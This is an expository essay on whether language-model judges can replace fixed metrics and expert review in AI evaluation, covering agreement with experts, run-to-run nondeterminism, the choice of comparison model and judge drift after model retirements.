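The agent passed the tests in 38% of its attempts, plus or minus 19 points. The researchers reviewed 15 changes and found none that a project could merge as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and one did not implement the core function correctly. They estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a change that had passed. The original authors had needed 1.3 hours on average for the whole task, so the agent had done useful work, but less than its test results suggested.

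This was a small study, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects themselves. METR (2026) then had four people who do maintain such projects review 296 AI-written changes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming issues scored with unit tests. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI system had written each change. Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026.

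The maintainers would have merged only 68% of those human-written changes. METR therefore treated 68% as the best score a system could reach. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests, and the systems' success rates fell by an average of 24 percentage points. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be smaller for current systems. The agents also had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a review.

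The 68% also shows a weakness of expert judgment. Maintainers turned down almost a third of the changes their own projects had accepted, although they rated most of the rejected changes as nearly ready. The unit tests would have accepted all 47 every time. So METR's two studies support the claim that a fixed metric can miss much of what experts care about, but the experts' verdicts are also inconsistent.

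Not everything the unit tests missed requires judgment. A program can check formatting, for instance, and many projects use one. Part of METR's gap comes from a narrow set of tests, which developers could widen without a model judge.

### How FrontierCode decides whether a change is fit to merge

Cognition, which sells the AI coding agent Devin, tries to close this gap with *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark released in October. It is meant to measure whether a project's maintainer would merge a system's code. More than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain and wrote down what they would look for in a review. Programs and a language model then apply these criteria to the submitted code, which no maintainer reads.

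FrontierCode 2.0 largely keeps the grading methods that Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, described for the first version:

| What the benchmark checks | How it checks | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| The change solves the problem | Runs tests on the new code | A fixed rule |
| The same, for tasks with many valid solutions | A model adapts the tests to details such as function names, and a program runs them | A fixed rule, after a model has edited it |
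| The project still builds and meets its style rules | Runs a command that must finish without an error | A fixed rule |
| The agent's own tests are meaningful | Runs them on the old code, where they must fail | A fixed rule |
| The change touches only what it needs to | Limits the files and the number of lines, and sometimes asks a model about the location | A fixed rule, sometimes with a model judge |
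| The code is well designed and readable | A model compares it with a written criterion | A model judge |

The maintainers mark a criterion as a blocker if they would refuse to merge a change that failed it. A change that misses a blocker scores zero, even if it meets every other criterion. Any other change scores the weighted share of the criteria it meets, so one that earns eight of ten possible points gets 80%.

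These criteria can catch faults that a test of the output would miss. In one task in the first version, the agent had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 printed the first line with the new function and the others directly. The user would see the same text either way, but if a developer later changed where the function sends its warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer had made proper use of the function a blocker.

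FrontierCode is good evidence that an evaluation can include qualities that ordinary unit tests miss, but it still relies heavily on fixed rules. Although Lu and colleagues had model judges available at little cost, they prefer tests for anything a program can check reliably and use a model for "soft qualities" such as readability.

The expert judgment in FrontierCode also took a lot of time. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each of the first version's 150 tasks, or more than 6,000 hours in total. Each author also had to try to earn a passing score with a bad solution, and to write a good solution that the criteria might wrongly reject. Once the criteria exist, the benchmark can grade any number of systems without asking the maintainers again. The human effort has moved from grading answers to deciding in advance what a good answer is, as with a fixed metric.

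The criteria also have a large effect on the results. Version 2.0 has more blockers, larger tasks and stricter requirements than version 1.1. Cognition reports that Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5% between the two versions, while the open-source model Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. The gap between the models grew from about 10 points to almost 28.

### How well models reproduce expert verdicts

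The argument is right that model judges cost far less than human raters. In *GPT as a measurement tool*, Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026) present GABRIEL, a software package that uses OpenAI's GPT models to rate texts on attributes a researcher describes in words, such as how "pro innovation" a speech is. They estimate that rating 240 State of the Union speeches on ten attributes costs $3.46 with GPT-5 and about $2,600 with people paid $15 an hour. Experts in a profession would cost much more.

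But a model judge is useful only if its verdicts resemble those of the experts it replaces. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested this for professional work. It describes an OpenAI benchmark of tasks that take a professional seven hours on average, drawn from 44 occupations. An expert in the occupation compares an AI system's work with a human professional's, without being told which is which, and says which is better. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so OpenAI also trained a model to make them.

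Patwardhan and colleagues code a preference for the AI system's work as 1, a preference for the human's as 0 and a tie as 0.5. If H is the expert's verdict and A the automated grader's, their agreement on one comparison is

agreement = 1 − |H − A|

Opposite verdicts score 0, and a tie against a clear preference scores 0.5. On average, the grader's agreement with experts was 65.7%, and the experts' agreement with each other was 70.8%. Calling every comparison a tie would score at least 50%, so the grader's margin over that baseline is at most about three quarters of the experts' margin.

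The grader also agreed less with experts when it assessed the stronger OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks because the grader could not grade them reliably. They still recommend human experts and do not consider the grader a full substitute for them.

Three studies make similar comparisons. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) had people and a model give partial credit for answers to business cases. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026) checked an automated grader on LongMemEval, a test of how well chatbots remember earlier conversations. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, had experts and an AI agent decide whether a piece of work met each criterion in a rubric.

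| Study | What counts as agreement | Judge and humans | Humans with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Same preference between two pieces of work, half credit for ties | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | Scores within ten percentage points | 40% | 46.7% |
| *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* | Same grade for an answer | 90.6% and 92.9% | 92.7% |
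| *MKA* | Same pass or fail on one criterion | 96.2% | 99.8% |

In all four studies, the judge agrees with people nearly as often as people agree with each other. This is a strong result for model judges, and anyone who rejects them for disagreeing with experts has to explain why it is acceptable for experts to disagree with each other.

Across the rows, people agree far more when they check one criterion than when they compare whole pieces of work. This comparison is loose because the studies cover different tasks, but it fits what happens when a rubric removes discretion. In MKA, the experts saw the task materials and the automated grader did not, so the rubric had to supply whatever context the grader needed. Like exact match, the grader sometimes failed work for not using the expected wording when experts accepted an equivalent. The 96.2% shows that a model can apply criteria that experts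 have already spelled out, not that it could have chosen those criteria itself.

Similar rates of agreement can also hide a consistent difference in scores. On average, the judge in the business study gave scores 6.4 percentage points higher than people did. If it raises every system's score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but more systems will clear a fixed pass mark.

For some purposes, a model judge needs to match only the experts' average judgment. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), a study of German tax law, human graders disagreed substantially about individual statements, but the model's scores ranked the statements much as the graders' average did. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A model that predicts a panel's average decision may well be more useful than one randomly chosen member of the panel.

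### Better than a citation count

Research assessment allows a direct comparison between a model judge and a fixed metric. In Britain's Research Excellence Framework, expert panels score articles from every university, and the results determine where about £14 billion of funding goes. Some panels also consider how often an article has been cited, which is a fixed metric, at least for people who use the same database.

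Citation counts are not a very good indicator of research quality. *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (2022) examined the 25 most cited articles in each of 34 fields and found no field in which all 25 received the top score, although seven fields came close. Thelwall (2025), in *Responsible Uses of Large Language Models for Research Evaluation*, reports that scores from language models correlate more strongly with expert scores than citation counts do in most fields. So model judges predict expert scores better than this fixed metric does, including in fields where citations are of little use.

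The comparison is indirect because the assessment body deleted the scores of individual articles. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) explains that researchers instead use the average score of the department that submitted the article. A model could do well on this test partly by recognizing the kind of work that strong departments produce. *Research evaluation with ChatGPT* (2024) reports that an earlier study found that, in clinical medicine, ChatGPT gave lower scores to articles from higher-scoring departments.

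A more serious problem is that ChatGPT's scores matched the experts' best when it received only the title and abstract, and less well when it received the full article. *A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT* (2025) infers that the model cannot really evaluate research and "only guesses at an appropriate score", though it considers the guesses useful. Advocates of model judges promised judgment that takes context into account, but a score based on an abstract is closer to an improved citation count.

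These results mostly come from older and smaller models, and newer ones may judge text more accurately. Kousha (2025), in *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?*, had models score departments' statements about their research conditions. In one field, the correlation with expert scores was 0.68 for ChatGPT-4o-mini and 0.81 for ChatGPT 5. The smaller model had a moderate to strong correlation in 32 of 34 fields. Kousha still doubts that anyone would consider even the strong correlations high enough to leave the assessment entirely to a model.

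Asirvatham and colleagues tested for guessing more directly. A model rating how much a speech supports environmental protection might use the relevant passages, or it might infer the answer from signs of the speaker's party. Their test removes everything about the environment from the speech and has the model rate it again. If the rating hardly changes, the model was guessing. They conclude that GPT mostly rates what is in the text and that, across more than 1,000 tasks people had labeled, it is "generally indistinguishable from human evaluators".

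This is probably the best evidence that a model can judge what it is asked to judge. Two of the three researchers did the work at OpenAI, which sells the models, but the comparison covers far more datasets than most such studies. The bigger limitation is the type of question. Any competent reader can judge how populist a speech sounds more easily than whether an engineer's design is good, and a model that can do the first may not be able to do the second.

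The claim that models make judgment repeatable also needs qualifying. GABRIEL asks the same question in the same words of every text, more consistently than any team of human raters could. Asirvatham and colleagues also found that different wordings of the same question gave similar results, though they do not promise the same answer every time, since "no stochastic model can promise that". Vaugrante and Hagendorff, however, found that changing the rating scale could change a judge's error considerably. Repeatable here means that a judge can apply roughly the same standard 100,000 times, which is less than a fixed metric offers.

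### Was cost the reason for fixed rules?

Even a model judge that matched experts perfectly would make fixed metrics unnecessary only if institutions had adopted those metrics to save money and labor. Daston's history of rules gives some support to the idea that they did. As Nguyen reports it, institutions turned complex judgments into explicit rules so that workers with little training could replace specialists. An employer who used rules for this reason would no longer need them if specialists became almost free.

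But Nguyen also retells a case from the sociologist Jennifer Lena that does not fit. The National Endowment for the Arts, an American government agency, decides which art projects receive federal money, and doing this well takes deep knowledge of each art form. Congress worried about nepotism and corruption in the experts' decisions, so it imposed a system based on ticket sales, which everyone can understand but which are weak evidence of whether the art is good. Nguyen mentions no complaint that the experts were expensive.

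Porter's thesis would predict this, since he argues that experts accept strict rules when outsiders distrust them. His accountant-kings, who would decide what each citizen owes in tax, would be no more acceptable if they worked for free. Likewise, a cheap model judge lowers the cost of evaluation but doesn't reduce outsiders' distrust.

Equal treatment is another reason for rules, and it has little to do with cost. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Bondage of Data Tyranny*, a reply to Nguyen, points out that some 15-year-olds are responsible and some 45-year-olds are immature, but the law still needs one age for voting or driving. Even if a model could assess every citizen's maturity for a fraction of a cent, and more accurately on average than an age limit, few people would want it to decide who may vote.

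The best defense of model judges is that they may deserve trust for reasons other than their price. A model has no relatives to favor, and a single model can judge every submission with the names removed. If Congress had been able to use such a judge for arts grants, it might have worried less about corruption and could have kept a better standard than ticket sales.

This reply addresses the fear that an individual judge will favor someone. It is less effective against distrust of the organization that runs the evaluation, which was the issue when railroads and power companies attacked the Army Corps. An AI company that tests its own system can choose the judge and write its prompt. OpenAI built GDPval's grader from one of its own models, and Cognition runs a benchmark for the kind of product it sells. Neither company hid this, and OpenAI published the evidence that the grader was less reliable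 on OpenAI's stronger models. But the judge's low price doesn't give rivals or customers the reason they need to trust the result.

The argument is strongest inside a development team. A team that compares two versions of its own system has nobody else to convince, and it probably used crude metrics mainly because expert review cost too much. If a model judge has matched experts on similar outputs, the team has little reason to keep a word-overlap score like BLEU. With model judges available, a company that reports only how often its coding agent passes unit tests can also no longer use the cost of checking the design and documentation as an excuse.

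The argument is much weaker for scores that buyers, competitors or regulators will use. It shows that a model judge can often come close to expert verdicts at a tiny fraction of the cost, at least when experts have said what to look for. Its supporters still have to show that such scores mean the same thing to people elsewhere, remain valid when the judge model changes, and do not depend on whose work is being judged. They also have to explain how someone could dispute a bad score and who would have to answer.

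## Whether a judge's score means the same thing elsewhere

An acre means the same to a stranger as to the person who measured it, and a portable score has the same property. Suppose two laboratories apply a test of the same name to the same set of outputs x and report the scores s<sub>1</sub>(x) and s<sub>2</sub>(x). The score is portable to within an error e if, whoever runs the laboratories and whatever the outputs,

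|s<sub>1</sub>(x) − s<sub>2</sub>(x)| ≤ e

If two laboratories' scores for the same system never differ by more than some amount e, a reader can compare systems that no single laboratory has tested together. When one laboratory publishes a score for system A, another publishes a lower score for system B, and the gap is larger than e, either laboratory would have put A ahead. If the gap is smaller, the reader cannot tell whether both would have. For exact match, e is zero as long as every laboratory cleans the outputs in the same way.

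A judge's score can be repeatable without meaning the same thing elsewhere. *Metrology for AI* (Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2019) takes the term "repeatability" from the science of measurement, where it means that successive measurements agree when the instrument, the operator and the setup stay the same. A kitchen scale that always reads 200 grams too high is repeatable, but its readings won't match those of an accurate scale.

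Welty and colleagues found this problem in WS353, a benchmark built on human ratings. For each of 353 word pairs, 13 to 16 people rated how similar the words are, and a system scores higher the more closely its ranking of the pairs matches theirs. When Welty and colleagues collected new ratings under the original guidelines, the systems they tested stayed in the same order. But the worst system scored higher on the original ratings than the best system did on one of the new sets. Someone comparing published scores from those two versions could therefore have ranked the two systems in the wrong order.

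A score can be portable without being valid, that is, without measuring the right thing. Exact match would give the correct answer about the tides a zero in every laboratory. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with 149 teams in which the public ranking of AI agents only partly predicted the ranking on a hidden test. The rank correlation was 0.69 for planning tasks and −0.13 for execution tasks, though the second figure covers only 13 teams and could easily be due to chance.

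A score can be compared with scores from elsewhere only if it has a named procedure, a shared scale and a known error. The name has to specify everything that affects the result, because changing the procedure in effect creates a new instrument. The scale has to be shared so that an 8 from one laboratory stands for the same quality as an 8 from another. Readers need to know the size of the error so they can tell which differences to ignore. Welty and colleagues point out that nobody uses a meterstick to find out which of two sheets of paper is thicker. AI researchers had done something similar when they used WS353 to compare four systems with published scores from 0.739 to 0.841, which it turned out to be too imprecise to separate.

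### How BLEU became comparable

Scores from fixed metrics were not reliably comparable across papers at first. BLEU's formula was public, and researchers regularly compared their BLEU scores with those in other papers. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) showed that many of these comparisons were unsound.

The formula counts matching words but does not define what counts as a word. One laboratory may treat "rich-text" as a single word while another splits it, which changes the sequences of words that can match. Some researchers also convert the text to lower case. Post scored one system's translations in 12 language directions, preparing the text in three common ways. The scores differed by about 1.0 point on average on the usual 100-point scale. The largest difference was for German to English, which scored 31.2 with one method and 33.0 with another.

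Other settings mattered more. Adding a second reference translation raised the score of an English–Finnish system from 22.04 to 25.25. Such differences were often larger than the improvements papers reported for new methods. Post also tried to work out which settings seven well-cited papers had used, but could not for four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

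Post's remedy was sacreBLEU, a program that downloads the reference translations, splits the text by its own rules and prints a short string recording settings such as the treatment of capitals, the number of references and the program's version. Researchers who study grammatical parsing had used a shared scoring program for decades, with good results.

Two sacreBLEU scores with the same signature string are comparable, but researchers had to report the string. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 papers, found that researchers often left it out and that some compared sacreBLEU scores with scores from other programs.

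BLEU was easy to fix because the settings and the text fully determine the score. An evaluator using a model judge can also publish the prompt, the model version and the settings, but has to run an experiment to find out whether these determine the verdict.

### Why temperature zero does not fix the verdict

A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and then picking one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable word, so the same judge with the same prompt should return the same verdict every time, and many evaluators assume that it does.

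Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why commercial services behave differently. Computers store the numbers in a model's calculations with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of additions, so one customer's result depends slightly on how busy the server is.

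Rounding differences usually have no visible effect on a model's output. But when two words are almost equally probable, rounding can decide which one the model picks, and that choice affects everything it writes afterwards. Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. After its engineers made the order of additions independent of the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical.

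Laboratories that run an open model on their own machines can now get exactly repeatable verdicts with a modest slowdown. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per word fragment as normal operation, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of two widely used programs. However, the guarantee covers only one installation. Another type of chip or software version may round differently, so a second laboratory may not get the same verdict.

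Customers of commercial services have less control. *LLM-42* (2026) notes that deterministic operation is used mostly for debugging and verification. In one of its tests, a single request that needed deterministic operation slowed the whole batch and cut the server's output by 56%.

Scores on benchmarks with fixed metrics can also vary, because rounding affects the system under test. Xin and colleagues changed only the load on a server, and the model's answer changed on 33 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that the number and version of the chips can change a model's answers too. Once the answers are stored, exact match always gives them the same score, so replacing it with a model judge adds a second source of variation.

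### Four judges, three leaderboards, ten runs

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) isolated this second source. Ayyagari, a researcher at Google, collected answers from ten AI systems once, then had four judges score those same answers ten times each at temperature zero, with the model version held constant. The principal judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the others were Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6.

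The study covered the leaderboards MT-Bench, Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts). On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, the judge compares each answer with one from a fixed older model. The flip rate on these two leaderboards is the probability that two runs of the same judge disagree about the same comparison.

| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Mean mark, MT-Bench |
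|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 9.58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 7.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 8.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | Not completed | 7.64 |

Most verdicts never changed. Gemini's verdict changed between runs on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and on those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. The differences between judges are harder to interpret. All four ran on one Google cloud platform, which may sometimes have returned a stored verdict instead of computing a new one. If so, the true flip rates are higher than the measured ones, and stored verdicts might explain part of Haiku's stability. Gemini also ran with the smallest reasoning budget the platform allows, which Ayyagari chose to save money, and it is unknown whether a larger budget would have made its verdicts more consistent.

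This study did not include OpenAI's models, but Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested two small ones, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on 29 pairs of answers of similar quality. At the default temperature, about 14% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict. At temperature zero, this fell to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other.

For portability, the last column of the table matters more than the flip rates. All four judges marked the same answers, yet their averages are up to 1.94 points apart on a 10-point scale. A system with a 9.0 from Gemini is below the average of these ten systems, and one with an 8.0 from Sonnet 4.6 is above it. A reader who sees only "MT-Bench: 9.0" and "MT-Bench: 8.0" would naturally draw the opposite conclusion. (Ayyagari's judges saw MT-Bench's follow-up questions without the first part of the conversation, so these marks are not comparable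 with the official ones either.)

A constant difference would be easy to correct, much as one converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. This only works if the judges put the systems in the same order. Ayyagari checked with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. If C is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D is the share they put in opposite orders, then, leaving ties aside,

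τ = C − D and C + D = 1, so D = (1 − τ) / 2

Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, with half the pairs in opposite orders. On Arena-Hard, tau was 0.64 between Gemini and Sonnet 4.5, which means they ordered 18% of the pairs oppositely, or about 8 of the 45 pairs that ten systems form. Tau was 0.42 between Gemini and Sonnet 4.6, which means they ordered 29% oppositely, or about 13 pairs.

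These were two of the three lowest values in the study. With only ten systems, a tau of 0.42 could also arise by chance between unrelated rankings (p = 0.11). A length limit had cut short about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers, and judges may differ in how they treat an unfinished answer. Gemini and Haiku agreed much better, at 0.87, and on AlpacaEval every pair of judges with complete results had a tau between 0.87 and 0.96. A published ranking therefore seems to stay fairly similar under a different judge on some tests but not on others, and a reader cannot tell which from a single judge's results.

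Ayyagari also listed 15 expected orderings, mostly based on a developer selling one model as better than another or a public leaderboard ranking it higher. Twelve held in all ten of Gemini's runs, but only eight held in every run of every judge that scored them. In one that failed, only Gemini placed Gemini 2.5 Pro above Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which may be self-preference or another effect of the unfinished answers. Ayyagari chose this small set by hand, so the failure rate is weak evidence about published claims in general.

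### What re-runs leave unchanged

The same study contains good evidence for model judges. Gemini put the same systems in its top three and top five in all ten runs. Every judge named the same winner each time it ran, and no system went from beating the older reference model overall to losing to it. Each score combines hundreds of verdicts, so most of the flips cancel out.

The two Sonnet judges' rankings varied more between runs. Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard differed in at least 51% of pairs of runs, and Sonnet 4.6's top five differed in 53%. The systems that changed places were nearly tied. Even Gemini reversed the order of two Llama models on AlpacaEval in four of its ten runs, but those models had beaten or tied the reference model at almost the same rate, 39.6% and 39.3%.

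Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts rather than from the judge. A benchmark's 500 prompts are a sample of what people might ask, and another 500 would give somewhat different scores. Ayyagari drew 20,000 random sets of prompts from the benchmark, allowing repeats, and recalculated the ranking for each set. Ayyagari counted two adjacent models on the leaderboard as separated if the higher one stayed ahead in at least 95% of the sets.

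By this test, six of the nine pairs of adjacent models on Gemini's Arena-Hard leaderboard cannot be separated. Six pairs were still unresolved when Ayyagari removed the variation between runs, in effect simulating a judge that scores consistently. Across seven combinations of judge and benchmark, this variation added only one unresolved pair in total. A fixed metric with the same number of prompts would also be imprecise, so replacing the judge with an answer key would not by itself make small differences on a leaderboard credible.

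Randomness is a fairly weak objection to model judges, at least when a score averages hundreds of verdicts. Disagreement between judges is a more serious obstacle, because averaging over many prompts removes random flips but keeps any consistent difference in what two judges reward.

### The model on the other side of the comparison

The choice of anchor can also change a ranking in pairwise judging. The anchor is a fixed model that every system is compared with. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use one because the number of pairs grows quickly when every system is compared with every other.

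In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters which model the other systems are compared against. They had five judges compare every pair of 22 systems (231 pairs) on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard's second version, about 866,000 comparisons in total. From these they worked out the ranking that each system would have produced as the comparison model, and checked each ranking against the full set of comparisons and a public leaderboard based on human votes.

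The best and worst systems made the poorest comparison models. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking based on OpenAI's o3, the strongest system in the set, had a tau of 0.82 with the full ranking. The ranking based on Gemma 3 27B, a middling system, had a tau of 0.96. The o3 ranking was less accurate because o3 beat every other system on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and when two systems both lose to o3, the result usually doesn't show which of them is better.

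The choice of comparison model, which few leaderboard readers notice, can matter at least as much as the choice of judge. Replacing the best comparison model with the worst lowered tau against the human ranking by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. By the formula above, this puts roughly 21 to 35 more of the 231 pairs in the opposite order from the human one. Replacing the best of the five judges with the worst lowered tau by 0.18 when the judges compared all the pairs.

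Human judges would probably also learn little from comparing a system with an opponent it can't beat. Unit tests and answer keys avoid this problem because they don't require an opponent. The score also depends on the opponent's strength, so a system that wins 70% of its comparisons with a weak model may win only 20% of those with a strong one.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a comparison model of middling ability. As systems improve, a model that was middling one year becomes the weakest the next, and the benchmark's maintainers have to replace it to keep the test informative. Scores from before and after the change are not comparable. They also calculate that 750 prompts are too few for close contests. An evaluator needs 617 comparisons that separate two systems to show reliably that one is better when it wins 55% of them. With o3 as the comparison model, only 45% of prompts separate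 a typical pair of systems, so the benchmark would need about 1,370 prompts.

### What better reporting can restore

Ayyagari proposes that leaderboards run each judge at least five times, publish the scores from every run, and treat neighboring systems as tied when resampling cannot separate them. They should repeat the test with a judge from a different developer and state the judge's version, temperature and reasoning budget. Don-Yehiya and colleagues would also have them report how often the comparison model separates two systems. None of this is very expensive. Ayyagari's whole study, with four judges and ten runs, cost about $5,000, but a fivefold increase in bills would matter to a team that evaluates small changes every day.

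Five runs of the judge are probably enough for an average over hundreds of prompts, but too few to settle a close individual verdict. In Yagubyan's data, a majority vote needed 11 runs to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 runs.

Re-running an evaluation cannot put two judges on the same scale. After a thousand runs, the average score Gemini gives on MT-Bench would still be near 9.6, and the average Sonnet 4.6 gives would still be near 7.6. Adding a second judge shows which rankings depend on the judge, and a ranking that several different judges support deserves much more trust elsewhere than any single score. But averaging the two judges' scores only creates a third scale, and the result, 8.6, is comparable only with other averages from the same two judges.

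A judging procedure is also harder to specify fully than BLEU was. Yagubyan's two judges agreed on the majority verdict for 76% of the questions, and a reworded prompt with the same meaning changed that verdict in 25% of the cases tested. An evaluator therefore has to publish the exact prompt, not just describe it as "a standard judging prompt".

A closer equivalent of sacreBLEU would be an open judge that everyone can download, with one prompt and a program that records the version, settings and hardware. If laboratories with the same equipment ran this judge with a method like that of Xin and colleagues, they could bring e close to zero. But researchers would have to agree on one judge and accept that it may be worse than the best commercial models. It would also make the same mistakes everywhere. On an industrial benchmark that Patel and colleagues cite, a model judge reached a reliability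 of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement, while human experts reached between 0.74 and 0.82 with one another.

Outsiders can use a commercial judge only as long as its provider keeps the model available. Ayyagari had planned to include an older version of Gemini Pro, but the platform withdrew it during the study. Evaluators who use such a judge are safest publishing the systems' answers along with the scores. Other laboratories can then mark those answers and their own systems' answers with whatever judge they have, which is inexpensive and avoids comparing scores from different judges. But they have to repeat the evaluation, whereas a reader of NIST's speech recognition results could just compare the error rates.

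## What happens to scores when the judge model changes

NIST could compare error rates from different years because it kept its test fixed. A benchmark with a model judge can lose the ability to compare scores over time even if its questions and prompt stay the same, because the judge is often a commercial product that its maker may change or withdraw.

Judge drift is a change in scores that comes from a change in the judge and not in the outputs it judges. Suppose a system's outputs change from x to y between two evaluations, while the evaluator moves from an old judge o to a new judge n. The reported change in the score is

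s<sub>n</sub>(y) − s<sub>o</sub>(x) = [s<sub>o</sub>(y) − s<sub>o</sub>(x)] + [s<sub>n</sub>(y) − s<sub>o</sub>(y)]

When the judge model changes, the change in a chatbot's score is the sum of its improvement, as the old judge would measure it, and drift, which is the difference between the two judges' scores for the new answers. Suppose the score rises from 7.0 under the old judge to 7.6 under the new one. If the old judge would have given the new answers 7.1, the improvement is 0.1 and the drift is 0.5. Exact match has no drift, since it gives the same answer the same score every year.

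Either the provider or the evaluator can change the judge. A provider can retrain the model behind a name without telling anyone, which Bavaresco and colleagues give as one reason results from closed judges are hard to reproduce. It can also withdraw the model, and then the evaluator has to find another. An evaluator can switch to a newer version or rewrite the prompt. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) had the same Gemini model rate a set of summaries again with stricter instructions, such as choosing the lower mark when torn between two. The average rating for overall quality fell by 0.23 on a scale of 0 to 1.

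### How AlpacaEval lost its judge

AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo as its default judge, according to the developers' documentation, tatsu-lab's *alpaca-eval*. EvalScope's *alpaca_eval* gives the exact version, gpt-4-1106-preview. The version mattered to the developers, who list a return to it among the bug fixes in tatsu-lab's *Releases*.

OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that the company announced the version's retirement on September 26, 2025, and shut it down on March 26, 2026. A later entry on the same page gives the date as October 23, 2026, but a user in the OpenAI forum thread *Deprecation notice* pointed out that the model had already been shut down in March. Nobody can now use OpenAI's service to add a system to the leaderboard with the original judge.

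The practical damage was probably small. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* reports that the developers had last updated the leaderboard in December 2024. They had also added GPT-4.1 as an optional judge in August 2025, but its scores are not comparable with the published ones. OpenAI will also shut down GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. It gave three months' notice, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months unless safety or compliance requires less.

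A model's withdrawal can also lead to a silent update. Make, a service for automating office work, told customers in *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026* that they did not have to do anything. GPT-4.1 would process their requests from then on, though the menu might still display the old model's name. Anyone who ran a judge through Make could have received scores from GPT-4.1 under the old model's name.

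TruthfulQA, a 2021 benchmark that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, used a judge trained from OpenAI's Curie model to recognize true answers. On January 4, 2024, OpenAI shut down Curie and the models customers had trained from it, including this judge. It recommended davinci-002 as a replacement and later scheduled that model's shutdown for September 2026. Other researchers trained substitute judges from Llama 2, an open model, so no provider can shut down the copies people already have.

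Pairwise benchmarks can also lose the model they compare others against. Arena-Hard originally used GPT-4-0314, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, and that model became unavailable on the same day as AlpacaEval's judge. Its saved answers still work for the old prompts, but nobody can collect its answers to new ones.

### Three ways a new judge can fail

An evaluator who replaces a judge might hope to convert the old scores to the new scale. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, explain when this is possible. They describe a judge's score for an output x as

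s(x) = g(w·z(x) + b)

Here z(x) is a list of ratings on separate criteria, such as soundness and novelty. The judge multiplies each rating by its weight in the list w, then adds up the results and a constant b. The function g turns this sum into the final mark, with higher sums giving higher marks. A new version of the judge may change b, w or g.

| What changes | What the evaluator sees | Repair |
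|---|---|---|
| The constant b | Scores rise or fall together, and the order stays the same | Convert the old scores |
| The weights w | Some outputs change places | Score the old outputs again, or keep the old judge |
| The function g becomes nearly flat | Most outputs get the same mark | Do not use the new judge for this task |

Suppose a judge rates research proposals from 1 to 10 on soundness and novelty. Proposal A gets (4, 2) and proposal B gets (3, 4). To keep the arithmetic simple, let b be zero and let g leave the sum unchanged. With a weight of 0.7 on soundness and 0.3 on novelty, the scores are

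A: 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.4

B: 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.3

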